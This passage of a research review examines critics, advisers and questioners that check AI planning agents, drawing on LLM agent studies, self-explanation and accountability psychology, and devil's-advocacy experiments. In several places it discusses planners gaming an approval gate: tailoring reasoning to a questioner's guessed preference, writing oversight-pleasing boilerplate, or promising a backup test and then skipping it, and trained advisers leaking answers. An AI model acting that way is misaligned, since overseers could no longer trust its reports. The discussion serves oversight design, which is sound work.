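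Feedback may also change what a model revises. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model sorted attempted revisions by type. Those made with feedback more often changed facts, completeness or logic, and less often changed tone or formatting. A planner that receives only "please continue" might mostly revise tone and formatting.

### When criticism spoils good work

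A critic can also make a plan worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple account of when interrupting an agent is worth it. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when it works alone, r the share of those failures that the interruptions rescue, and d the share of its successes that they spoil. The change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

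which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

Suppose a critic corrects half of a planner's failures but turns a tenth of its successes into failures. If the planner fails 20% of the time, the critic raises the success rate by two percentage points. If the planner improves and fails only 10% of the time, the same critic lowers the success rate by four points.

Vasudev and colleagues used a small model to predict whether an agent was about to fail. The model rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a test of questions that require combining several facts, the score of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version of the system. On simulated household tasks, the best version raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate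 from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Better predictions would not have solved the problem. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 57% without interruptions, 51% when interrupted because the critic predicted failure, and 49% when interrupted at random at the critic's usual rate. All the spoiled HotPotQA runs were interrupted in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. A fuller explanation of the suspected fault didn't reliably help either. It raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

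Some of what the formula counts as rescue or spoiling is luck, since an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time with no critic present. Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, partly avoid this by looking at tasks that an agent either never solved or always solved without the critic. In their system, also called Opera, a critic follows a coding agent through a long task. The critic reads the agent's messages, including the output of its commands, but cannot open files or run tests. The usual critic was GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model than the agents it criticised, so the paper is better evidence of how agents respond to criticism than of whether weak critics can give it.

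With the critic, the stronger of the four agents solved more tasks that they had never solved alone, but also failed more tasks that they had always solved alone. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger models act on feedback more readily, so sound criticism helps them more and needless criticism hurts them more. The agents' recorded responses to the critic fit this explanation. The weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, resolved only about half of the most common faults that the critic pointed out, while the stronger agents resolved most. But there were only four agents, and the models differ in many ways besides strength.

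The weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, nevertheless gained the most on two of the three benchmarks, both tests of practical software work. It improved by 12.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, while Qwen3.8-27B gained 7.9 and 4.0. The formula accounts for this because Qwen3.5-9B failed about three-quarters of the Terminal-Bench tasks without the critic. Even a low rescue rate therefore fixed many tasks, and it had few successes that the critic could turn into failures. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B solved nothing with or without the critic, whereas Qwen3.8-27B rose from 32.4% to 41.3%.

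Opera limits the damage by having the critic's model check each criticism against the visible evidence before the agent sees it, and check again before treating a fault as fixed. Without these checks, Qwen3.8-27B's gain fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9 to 4.5 on DeepSWE. Even a strong critic evidently makes many criticisms that the agent is better off not seeing.

Mei and colleagues also let agents criticise themselves. On DeepSWE, this raised the scores of both Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points. They take this as a sign that the agents were failing to use knowledge they already had, which is also the explanation that Vrabac and colleagues give for *Socrates*. But self-criticism took extra computation, and no agent was given the same extra computation without criticism. Self-criticism also helped much less when the tasks were too hard for the agent.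 Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from criticising itself, but at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6-Sol's criticism on the two benchmarks where it could solve any tasks.

### Training a small adviser

A critic's ability seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave the same drafts to smaller and larger critics. Another model judged the larger critics' comments to be better, but the revised drafts improved by about the same amount on average. When the researchers gave the same comments to different revising models, the larger models benefited more from them. The study tested creative and practical writing and used language models as judges, but it suggests that a weak critic might still help a strong planner.

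Training can make a small critic much more useful. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics to watch larger coding agents and comment every five or ten steps. The critics had to name the agent's errors and suggest a direction, but could not dictate commands or code. They were tested on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. An untrained critic with 4 billion parameters raised the scores of five of six agents, in most cases by less than four points, and lowered the sixth from 20.4% to 16.8%. After training on examples from a much stronger model, a critic of the same size raised all six scores by 5.6 to 14.4 points.

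Insight accounts for only part of the improvement. The system also told agents to submit their work once they had used 100 of their 150 steps. When working alone, one agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, had submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs, so this reminder may explain much of its improvement.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested critics that were allowed to give the solution. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic and could go into detail, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic on 23 of 50 tasks. When the critic had to stay general, this happened on only one task, but the agent solved 22 tasks instead of 32. The restriction did no harm with trained critics of 8 billion parameters, where the one trained to stay general did about one point better than the one trained to give details. This makes sense, since forbidding a critic to give answers makes little difference if it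 wouldn't have known them.

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter adviser without a teacher. They stopped an agent at a random step and had the adviser write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continued from the same point with each one, and training reinforced the advice that led to success. Training left the agent unchanged.

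The main task was to answer questions by combining evidence from several passages. The agent, built on the same small model, succeeded 21.6% of the time alone and 23.3% with the untrained adviser. With the trained adviser, it reached 46.9%. Training the agent until it stopped improving gave 49.7%, only slightly more. Training a new adviser for that improved agent raised its success rate to 63.6%.

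The same adviser also helped much larger models that had played no part in its training. It raised the score of Kimi K3, one of the larger openly available models, from 38.6% to 51.0%. With an untrained small adviser, Kimi K3's score fell to 34.4%, and with another copy of itself as adviser, it fell to 30.2%. A weak adviser trained on this task was therefore much more useful than a strong one that was not.

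Kimi K3's starting score may have been low because the researchers limited each run to 8,192 tokens, which could hurt a model inclined to search at length. On a different search task, the most useful advice for the larger of two agents was to stop and answer with the evidence it already had, while the smaller one mostly needed to search more. The adviser may therefore have learned partly how to cope with the conditions of the test. The benefit of advice also varied by task. On that same search task, the adviser that had helped Kimi K3 so much lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of a supplied set of passages, a separately trained adviser raised the three larger models' scores by 0.8 to 6.2 points.

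Training on outcomes rewards the adviser when the task succeeds, whatever the agent says about its progress, so a pleasing reply earns no reward. A designer of a questioner might want this property, but the same training also rewards giving away the answer. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on a problem solvable in one step, the adviser's best strategy is to solve it and tell the agent what to write. A questioner trained this way could learn to put the solution into a question.

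### Criticism from someone who cannot see the work

All these critics could see the work, or a record of it that included the results of the agent's actions. A questioner gets only the planner's account, and how much of the benefit it would lose depends on what the criticism relies on.

Jin and colleagues' reuse of critiques unintentionally tested whether a critic needs to see the answer being revised. When critiques were chosen at random, almost every answer received comments that the weak model had written about a different attempt at the same problem. These comments still produced about 83% of the gain from critiques written for each answer on IFEval, and about 54% on GPQA. So a good part of the help did not depend on seeing the particular answer, though the critic had seen another answer by the same model, probably with similar mistakes. A plain request to revise might have produced that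 part of the gain too.

The rest seems to depend on details that a planner could easily leave out. In one Opera run, an agent had to write a function that recognised an email program's built-in mailboxes, but its first version could never recognise them. After the critic pointed this out, the agent rewrote the function and tested the logic on a separate copy of the list. The critic could see that the agent had not run the function itself, and kept the matter open until it did. If a questioner had asked, "Did you test it?", the agent could have answered yes in good faith. The questioner would have had to ask exactly what the agent ran, and notice that the reply described something other than the function.

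The risk of spoiling good work also applies to questioners, and an approval gate may increase it, because the questioner challenges every plan before it starts and most of a capable planner's plans are sound. A question might do less damage than a warning or an instruction, because a planner that isn't sycophantic can answer it and keep its plan. None of these experiments measured how often questions alone spoil a plan. Someone deploying a questioner could estimate this with Vasudev and colleagues' method, which compares results with and without the intervention on 50 to 100 trial tasks.

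Most of these results also don't bear on approval. In Jin and colleagues' loop, an answer key decides whether the revised answer is good enough. The trained advisers give advice and then leave the agent to act. Opera's critic does judge whether a fault is gone, and can delay an agent that tries to finish too early, but it accepts a fix only on visible evidence such as a test result or an edit. A weak questioner would have to make the same judgement from the planner's description alone.

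## People who must explain themselves to someone else

A critic affects a planner through what it says and through the work the planner does to respond. Psychologists have studied how this work affects people, using listeners who contribute little or nothing. In some experiments, people explain a text to themselves, and in others they expect to justify their views to a stranger.

### Explaining a text one sentence at a time

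Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, gave 24 eighth-grade students a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system from a biology textbook, with each sentence printed on its own sheet. Fourteen students had to explain each sentence after reading it, and if an explanation was vague, the experimenter asked questions like "What do you mean?" The other ten read the passage twice without prompts. Both groups took a test before and after.

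The prompted students improved by 32 percentage points and the others by 22. On the hardest questions, which required students to infer things the passage didn't state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Eight of the 14 prompted students finished with a fully correct model of how blood circulates, compared with two of nine in the other group, excluding a tenth student who had one at the start.

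The second reading was supposed to equalise study time, but the prompted students took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the others 1 hour 6 minutes. The unprompted students gained more per hour, about 20 points against 15, though a second hour of study probably teaches less than the first. It is hard to say how much of the 10-point difference came from explaining, because no group spent the extra hour on the text in some other way. The encouragement control in *Socrates* addresses this problem.

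The prompts also contained some information. At 22 places, the experimenter asked what a particular part of the system was for. The textbook gave the purpose of only half of these parts, and many of the hardest test questions depended on purposes it left out. The prompts therefore pointed students towards what they would need for the test. But the prompted students worked out 73% of the unstated purposes correctly, so the questions did draw out conclusions that nobody had given them.

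About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong. Chi and colleagues found no sign that these mistakes harmed learning, and suggested that later sentences gave students a chance to notice them. One student believed that blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart first, he corrected himself in his next explanation. A planner explaining its own plan has no textbook to correct it. If it says that last night's backup will cover any mishap, nothing later in the plan will contradict this, so it has to check the storage bucket to find out whether the backup is there.

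Chi and colleagues also think it matters that the students explained in small pieces. They contrast these students with one in another researcher's study, who had read about blood clots and had to explain how a cut heals. The student first gave the book's account, in which platelets form a scab, but when asked for a personal theory said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. Each account was complete, so the student could hold both without noticing that they conflicted. A questioner might find more by asking about one step at a time than by asking the planner to explain the whole plan.

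Later research supports the general effect. A meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons and found that prompts to self-explain raised learning by 0.55 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner would do better than about 71% of unprompted ones. The effect varied by type of prompt, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023). It was 0.87 for prompts about the meaning of a concept, 0.68 for prompts to explain and 0.42 for prompts to justify. Metacognitive prompts, which ask people to reflect on their own thinking, had an effect of only 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero with just three comparisons. "Are you sure?" is closer to a metacognitive prompt than "How would you restore the backup?" is.

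The benefit may not last. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains immediately after the prompts, but much less evidence of gains in ordinary classrooms or after a delay. A benefit that fades matters less for a planner, which can act on an improved plan straight away. More importantly, these students were learning new material from a reliable source, whereas a planner has to find faults in its own plan.

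### Audiences with known and unknown views

A planning agent that needs approval for its plan has more to gain by pleasing its questioner than the students in these experiments had by pleasing the experimenter. Research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to others, is therefore more relevant.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began publishing experiments on this in 1983. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his early work, describes one in which some people expected to justify their opinions to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative. These people shifted their stated opinions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Others, who didn't know the person's views, kept their own opinions but thought in more complex ways. They seemed to be anticipating objections, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism.

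Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, repeated the comparison with 325 people and added a test of commitment. The topics were affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative or did not describe. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policy, and the other half did so afterward.

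Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and could not see why anyone disagreed got a 1. One who weighed horror at some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3. The opinion ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
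|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, an audience whose views they didn't know produced the most complex thinking, while an audience whose views they knew pulled their opinions towards its own. When people gave their opinion first, having any audience made their thinking simpler, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right. Anonymous participants thought in about equally complex ways in either order, so committing to an opinion simplified thinking only when people had to defend it to someone.

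Tetlock and colleagues found that people shifted their opinions toward a known audience's view only when they wrote down their thoughts first. The researchers had expected the shift to happen almost automatically, with or without time to think. Much of it disappeared once they adjusted for the content of those thoughts. People apparently imagined how the other person saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves. If a planner did the same, its written reasoning would look like an honest route to the plan the questioner happened to prefer, and reading it would not reveal the problem.

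Everyone in this experiment knew about the conversation before giving an opinion, but they wrote down their thoughts at different times. One of the 1983 experiments, about a murder trial, varied when people learned that they would have to justify their verdict. According to Psych Safety, accountability made them less likely to fit the evidence to a theory they already held, but only if they knew about it before seeing the evidence.

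Late accountability can also lead people to persist with a failing policy. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which people managing such a policy were most likely to put more resources into it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An approval gate is somewhat like a sceptical board with power over someone's job.

But complex thinking isn't the same as good judgement. Opinions on the death penalty can't be marked right or wrong, and even the best group in the table averaged only 2.05 out of 7. The measure also depends on wording. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that researchers code a president's rhetoric as more complex if it is full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although". Language models produce these words easily, so a questioner that treats a balanced tone as evidence of careful thought would be easy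 to satisfy.

### Asking how someone reached a decision

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), the standard review of this research, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the arrangement. People are most likely to think hard and critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know and which cares more about how they reached the decision than about a particular result. They add that the audience should be reasonably well informed. A questioner much weaker than its planner might not be, and the planner might realise that the questioner would accept almost any answer.

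The preference for questions about process has some support. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites experiments in which people who had to justify their process were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing investment, and made probability estimates that better matched how often things happened. But the paper also identifies a flaw in most of these comparisons. People accountable for their process usually didn't know what the evaluator considered a good process, while people accountable for outcomes often knew how the researchers would score them. So some of the apparent benefit of asking about process may come from not knowing what the evaluator wants.

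This matters outside the laboratory because organisations tend to tell people what a good process looks like. Patil and colleagues warn that employees may then follow the accepted procedure mainly to appear competent, even if it is defective. A planner that has learned to write "standard backup procedure" would be doing much the same. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports a related tendency among advertising staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that their own constituency would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

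Patil and colleagues suggest tone as another possible explanation, which researchers have yet to test properly. They point out that "we ask that you explain" and "you will be required to explain" convey different levels of respect, and that experimenters may have treated the process groups more politely.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no clear overall difference between holding people accountable for their process and for their outcomes. Process accountability did better by 0.96 standard deviations on simple tasks, and outcome accountability did better by 0.48 on complex ones. Planning is usually complex, so this pattern would count against questioning a planner about its process. But results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and the complexity ratings are debatable,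 since the raters classed thinking up new products as the simplest task. The paper also lists the same group sizes (207 and 215) for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), one of the seven papers that reported these experiments, suggests why complexity might matter. Across its three studies, process accountability improved judgements when people could weigh each cue separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Having to explain a judgement seems to help with the analytical part of it, which is the easiest part to put into words.

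Some effects of accountability may also be less reliable than the early studies suggested. Vieider reported in 2009 that accountability made people less loss averse, meaning less inclined to give losses more weight than equal gains. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tested which of two kinds of accountability was responsible, and found no effect from either in two experiments. This is a reason not to assume that accountability improves judgement in general, though it does not bear directly on the difference between known and unknown audiences.

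### What this predicts for a planner

All of this evidence comes from people, so applying it to language models is an inference. If it does apply, the questioner should start asking before the planner has settled on a plan, and the planner should not be able to guess which plan the questioner would like.

*Socrates* meets the first condition only in part. The planner writes its report before the first question arrives, so it resembles the people who gave their opinion first. The questioner could instead start when the planner has only the task, asking which ways of moving the database it is considering and what would make each one fail. The gate could still apply to the finished plan. The fresh copies in *Socrates* may help, since each new planner starts a session with no plan of its own to defend.

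However, a planner may not get defensive for the reason people do. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people who have taken a position don't want to seem unwilling to stand by it. It isn't clear that a language model has this concern, and a sycophantic one may do the opposite and abandon a sound plan as soon as someone questions it. Late questions could also lead a model to defend its plan without any wish to save face, because the plan stays in the conversation and influences what the model writes next.

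The second condition is hard to maintain. Each question hints at what the questioner checks for, and each refusal is a stronger hint. After three questions about encryption, a planner is likely to write a lot about encryption in its next plan, but it may still not have tried to restore the backup. The planner can probably guess what the questioner is looking for more easily when both agents run on the same model, as they did in *Socrates*. Periodically changing the questioner or clearing the planner's memory would make guessing harder, but neither would undo what the planner had learned in training about the answers its grader rewards.

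A company can disclose the questioner's standards while hiding its preferences. For example, it can tell the planner that it will have to explain how it knows the backup works, without revealing whether the questioner would rather move the database all at once or in stages. This tells the planner what evidence to collect without telling it what to conclude. Disclosing the standard can still encourage the kind of performance that Patil and colleagues describe, unless a planner that hasn't tested the backup would struggle to describe the test convincingly.

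Researchers could test these predictions by running Tetlock's design on planners. They could tell some planners that the questioner favours speed, others that it favours caution, and the rest nothing, and send the questions either before or after each planner writes its plan. A group with no questioner would show whether late questions are worse than none, as they were for complexity in the 1989 experiment. Tetlock had no way to test opinions about the death penalty by carrying them out, but a migration either works or fails, so researchers could score the plans by running them on a test server.

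## Devil's advocates in experiments on business planning

Tetlock and colleagues measured how people thought before anyone challenged them. Business researchers have tested what happens after someone does, mostly by having students make plans for imaginary companies. Since 1969 they have compared three procedures.

Suppose a coffee roaster's only plant is running at full capacity, and the managers have to decide whether to build a second. Under the expert approach, a staff planner writes a report that recommends building it, assuming that supermarket sales will keep growing by 10% a year and that coffee beans will stay cheap. The managers read the report and decide.

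Devil's advocacy adds a critique of the plan. The advocate points out that one supermarket chain accounted for most of last year's growth, that its contract ends in the spring, and that a half-empty plant would lose money. The advocate doesn't have to say what the company should do instead.

Dialectical inquiry replaces the critique with a complete counter-plan that starts from the opposite assumptions. For example, the counter-plan might assume that supermarket sales will soon stall and beans will soon become expensive, and propose that the company rent spare capacity from another roaster and open its own cafés. After the two sides debate, the managers form their own plan, which may borrow from both. The name refers to the philosopher Hegel's dialectic, in which a thesis and its antithesis lead to a synthesis.

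Richard Mason brought this procedure into business planning with a field study in 1969. According to Simko's *An empirical investigation of dialectical inquiry in group problem-solving technologies* (1992), Mason found a company whose top executives were split between two opposite views of how to run it. He presented the case for each side and showed that every piece of the company's operating data could support either plan. The executives disagreed about assumptions, not about the data as they had believed. They then wrote a new plan.

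A questioner is not allowed to offer a counter-plan, such as proposing that the roaster open cafés, so it matters whether one is necessary. It can still ask how much of last year's growth came from the largest customer, and that question covers much of what the critique does. If criticism alone works as well as a counter-plan, the ban on proposing solutions reduces a questioner's usefulness less than it might seem to.

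### The dispute over counter-plans

Mason and his colleague Ian Mitroff later used dialectical inquiry in other organisations and reported that it helped. But these field studies had no comparison groups or statistics, as Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro (1984) point out in *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies*, and they measured success by the opinions of the participants or the researchers themselves.

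Richard Cosier, another management researcher, argued in a 1981 article that people might get the same benefit from devil's advocacy as from a counter-plan, because it makes them examine their assumptions without having to specify another course of action. Mitroff replied that the point was to specify another course of action. As Simko quotes him, he saw dialectical inquiry as a way for people with a stake in the decision to invent new alternatives through heated debate, whereas experiments were better suited to choosing among alternatives already listed.

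Both had a point. The field studies could not show that the procedure worked, because nobody knew what the executives would have decided without it. But in Cosier's experiments, people were typically given a written plan and counter-plan and had nobody to debate with, so he wasn't testing quite the same procedure as Mason.

### Predictions and profits

Several of these experiments used a prediction task. In one, which Schwenk and Cosier (1980) report in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, 96 business undergraduates predicted the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings. They had three cues, which were the company's ability to pay its short-term bills, the speed at which it sold its stock, and its debt. In its simplest form, such a task follows the equation

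y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + e,

where y is the number to predict, the x's are the cues, the b's are their weights and e is random noise. The experimenter chooses the weights and the noise, and so controls R², the share of the variation in y that the cues explain. If R² is 0.7, even a student who knows the weights exactly will leave 30% of the variation unexplained.

Each student received an expert's plan alone, with a critique, or with a counter-plan. Schwenk and Cosier concluded that a critique encourages people to examine the expert's assumptions, whereas a counter-plan encourages them to choose between two contradictory plans. They suggested that people who get a critique may be more inclined to form their own assumptions from the data. If so, the critique works much like the question about overfitting in *Socrates*, by sending the planner back to the evidence.

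Schwenk repeated the experiment in 1982 with a fourth condition, in which students received both the critique and the counter-plan. According to Simko, students in the two conditions with a critique did better than those in the two without. The critique seems to have been the useful part, at least in that experiment.

Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results of the prediction tasks, which made them doubt how earlier researchers had set up the two methods. One method might look better only because of what the students read last.

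An earlier experiment by Cosier and colleagues shows why a planner's opinion of its adviser isn't enough to judge whether the advice helped. Eighty-four MBA students made predictions with advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. The students considered the conflicting advice more helpful, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, an experiment with groups that worked together online, groups that used dialectical inquiry thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply than groups that sought consensus, but their decisions were no more effective. A planning agent may likewise call a question helpful without having learned anything from it.

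Cosier and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles planning more closely. In Simko's account, 108 undergraduates each managed a small shop that sold two products. They made eight rounds of decisions about prices, product mix, advertising and promotion. After the second round, some received an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique, some a plan with a counter-plan, and a control group received no plan. The researchers had secretly placed the shops in three kinds of market.

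Students with the critique made more profit than those with the expert's plan or the counter-plan in all three markets, and more than the control group in two. Profit is a better measure than a judge's opinion of a plan, though the researchers wrote the rules that determined profit. However, in a later experiment with three decision contexts, Cosier found no overall difference between the critique and the counter-plan.

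### Groups that split up to disagree

In the group version of devil's advocacy, people produce the criticism themselves. *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) describes a typical procedure. One subgroup writes a plan and its assumptions while the other stays out of the discussion. The second subgroup then looks for faults, the first revises the plan where it finds the criticism valid, and they continue until both accept the result. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup writes a rival plan from contrary assumptions, and the whole group has to reach agreement after a debate.

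In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both procedures with consensus. Groups of MBA students analysed a written business case and recommended a strategy. In the consensus groups, everyone worked on one plan together. Judges who taught or researched management then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

Simko reports that both forms of conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working with their group and accept its decision.

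Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the experiment with middle managers instead of students. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, they report that conflict again produced better decisions and lower acceptance, but this time they found no difference between the two forms of conflict. With practice, groups under all three procedures made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably.

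Low acceptance is a practical problem for a company whose managers have to carry out a plan they dislike. It could also matter for agents, since a planner that adds a trial restore only to pass the approval gate might skip it once the work begins, and a questioner without tools would not notice.

The effect on satisfaction is less consistent. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) used the 1986 design in a computerised business game with 16 groups of students and eight of managers. Members of both kinds of conflict group were more satisfied with the process than members of consensus groups, and many found the debates exhilarating. Dialectical groups also invested more in factories and research than the others. Chanin and Simko interpret this as better long-term planning, but spending more on a factory is not always wise.

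In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared groups with their own members to find out why splitting a group would improve its plan. Under either form of conflict, the group's recommendations and assumptions were better than those of its average member and, according to Simko, better than those of its best member. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average or best member. Schweiger and Sandberg conclude that conflict makes better use of members' individual abilities.

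This resembles the idea that questions help a planner use knowledge it already has. But the members of a group may know different things, so a group has more unused knowledge to draw on than a single planner does. The procedures also differ in more than conflict, because a group that hears a critique goes back over its plan, while a consensus group may stop once everyone agrees. Like Jin and colleagues' tests of weak critics, these experiments lack an equivalent of the encouragement control, which here would be consensus groups that had to revise their plans for as long as the critiqued groups did, but without hearing objections.

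### Pooling the results

The studies by Chanin and colleagues had widely differing results. In their 1984 experiment, 94 students formed 24 teams and ran competing firms for three simulated years. Six teams used devil's advocacy, and six used a version of dialectical inquiry in which members wrote separate plans, debated them and combined them. The other teams used one of two methods meant to avoid conflict. In the nominal group technique, members wrote down their ideas alone before discussing and voting on them. In the Delphi method, members submitted plans individually and received a summary of everyone's answers, without meeting to discuss them.

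| Method | Teams in the top half of their industry | Average return on investment | Average net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry | 6 of 6 | 16.13% | $363,000 |
| Devil's advocacy | 3 of 6 | 13.76% | $240,000 |
| Nominal group technique | 2 of 6 | 13.63% | $218,000 |
| Delphi | 1 of 6 | 9.37% | $83,000 |

Here devil's advocacy was barely better than a method without any planned conflict, and dialectical inquiry beat both. One can express the gap between the top two rows as an effect size,

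d = (M₁ − M₂)/s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average returns and s is the standard deviation within the groups. With the standard deviations that Chanin and colleagues report, d is about 1.55, which is very large. But with only six teams on each side, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.8, so the true effect could be modest or enormous. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the teams competed in the same markets and one team's success came partly at another's expense. The paper also contains at least one impossible figure. All six dialectical teams ranked between first and fourth, so the standard deviation of their ranks could not exceed about 1.6, but the paper lists it as 2.3.

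A meta-analysis combines many such studies, usually by putting their results on a common scale like d. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) used this method to try to settle the dispute, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to Simko's summary of the outcome, neither method was better than the other at introducing conflict into strategic decisions.

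That answer favours Cosier in practice, because a counter-plan takes more work than a critique and its supporters need to show that it achieves more. An average difference near zero doesn't rule out that a counter-plan is worth the effort for some decisions. Mitroff's argument was about such decisions, where nobody has yet thought of a good alternative.

Later experiments also found neither method consistently better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two methods in 25 groups. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions, but the groups took longer to write their plans. Tung and Quaddus studied 37 groups that used meeting software and found both methods better than consensus, but their comparison of the two methods gave mixed results.

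In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies since Mason's. He found that the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry while the experiments favour devil's advocacy, so the evidence is still divided on the old dispute. He also found that results depended on whether participants were active or passive, and that managers lead the process in the field studies but are missing from the experiments.

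Intelligence agencies are interested in the same question because a 2004 law requires American analysts to use structured techniques of this kind. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) drew a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. He also found that weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and his own experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. A questioner might therefore do better to ask how reliable the roaster's sales forecast is than what could go wrong with the new plant.

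### Carping and objective advocates

The tone and medium of criticism may affect how useful it is. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, gave a case problem to groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer, and compared an expert's plan, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in both settings. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups under the other two procedures. This result also favours criticism without a counter-plan.

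The groups that communicated by computer also considered more solutions than those that met in person, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree. They were more satisfied with the process and equally satisfied with the outcome. The computer groups are more comparable to a planner and a questioner, which also exchange text.

Valacich and Schwenk varied the advocate's tone in a second experiment, reported in *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995). Participants read the criticism in a consultant's report, which was either objective or "carping" (emotional and fault-finding). For the coffee roaster, an objective advocate might write that the supermarket's contract ends before the new plant would open. A carping advocate might write that only somebody who had never read a contract could have proposed the plant.

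People who read the objective report made better decisions. The carping report did the most damage in groups that met in person. These groups considered the fewest alternatives, reached the worst solutions, and agreed in the fewest rounds of voting. A company that judged a questioner by how quickly discussions ended could therefore reward the kind of challenge that makes plans worse.

A question can also be hostile. "Did anybody even read the contract?" makes the same accusation as the hostile report, and the planner can answer it with just "yes". "When does the contract end?" is neutral and requires a date. Language models don't take offence as people do, so a hostile tone may not harm their planning in the same way, although a sycophantic planner might give in to it.

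### Advocates who ask

Unlike a questioner, most of these advocates read the plan and often the case behind it, so they can check what the planner says against the material. They also make claims of their own. An advocate can tell the managers that the supermarket's contract ends in the spring, while a questioner depends on the planner to look that up and report it correctly.

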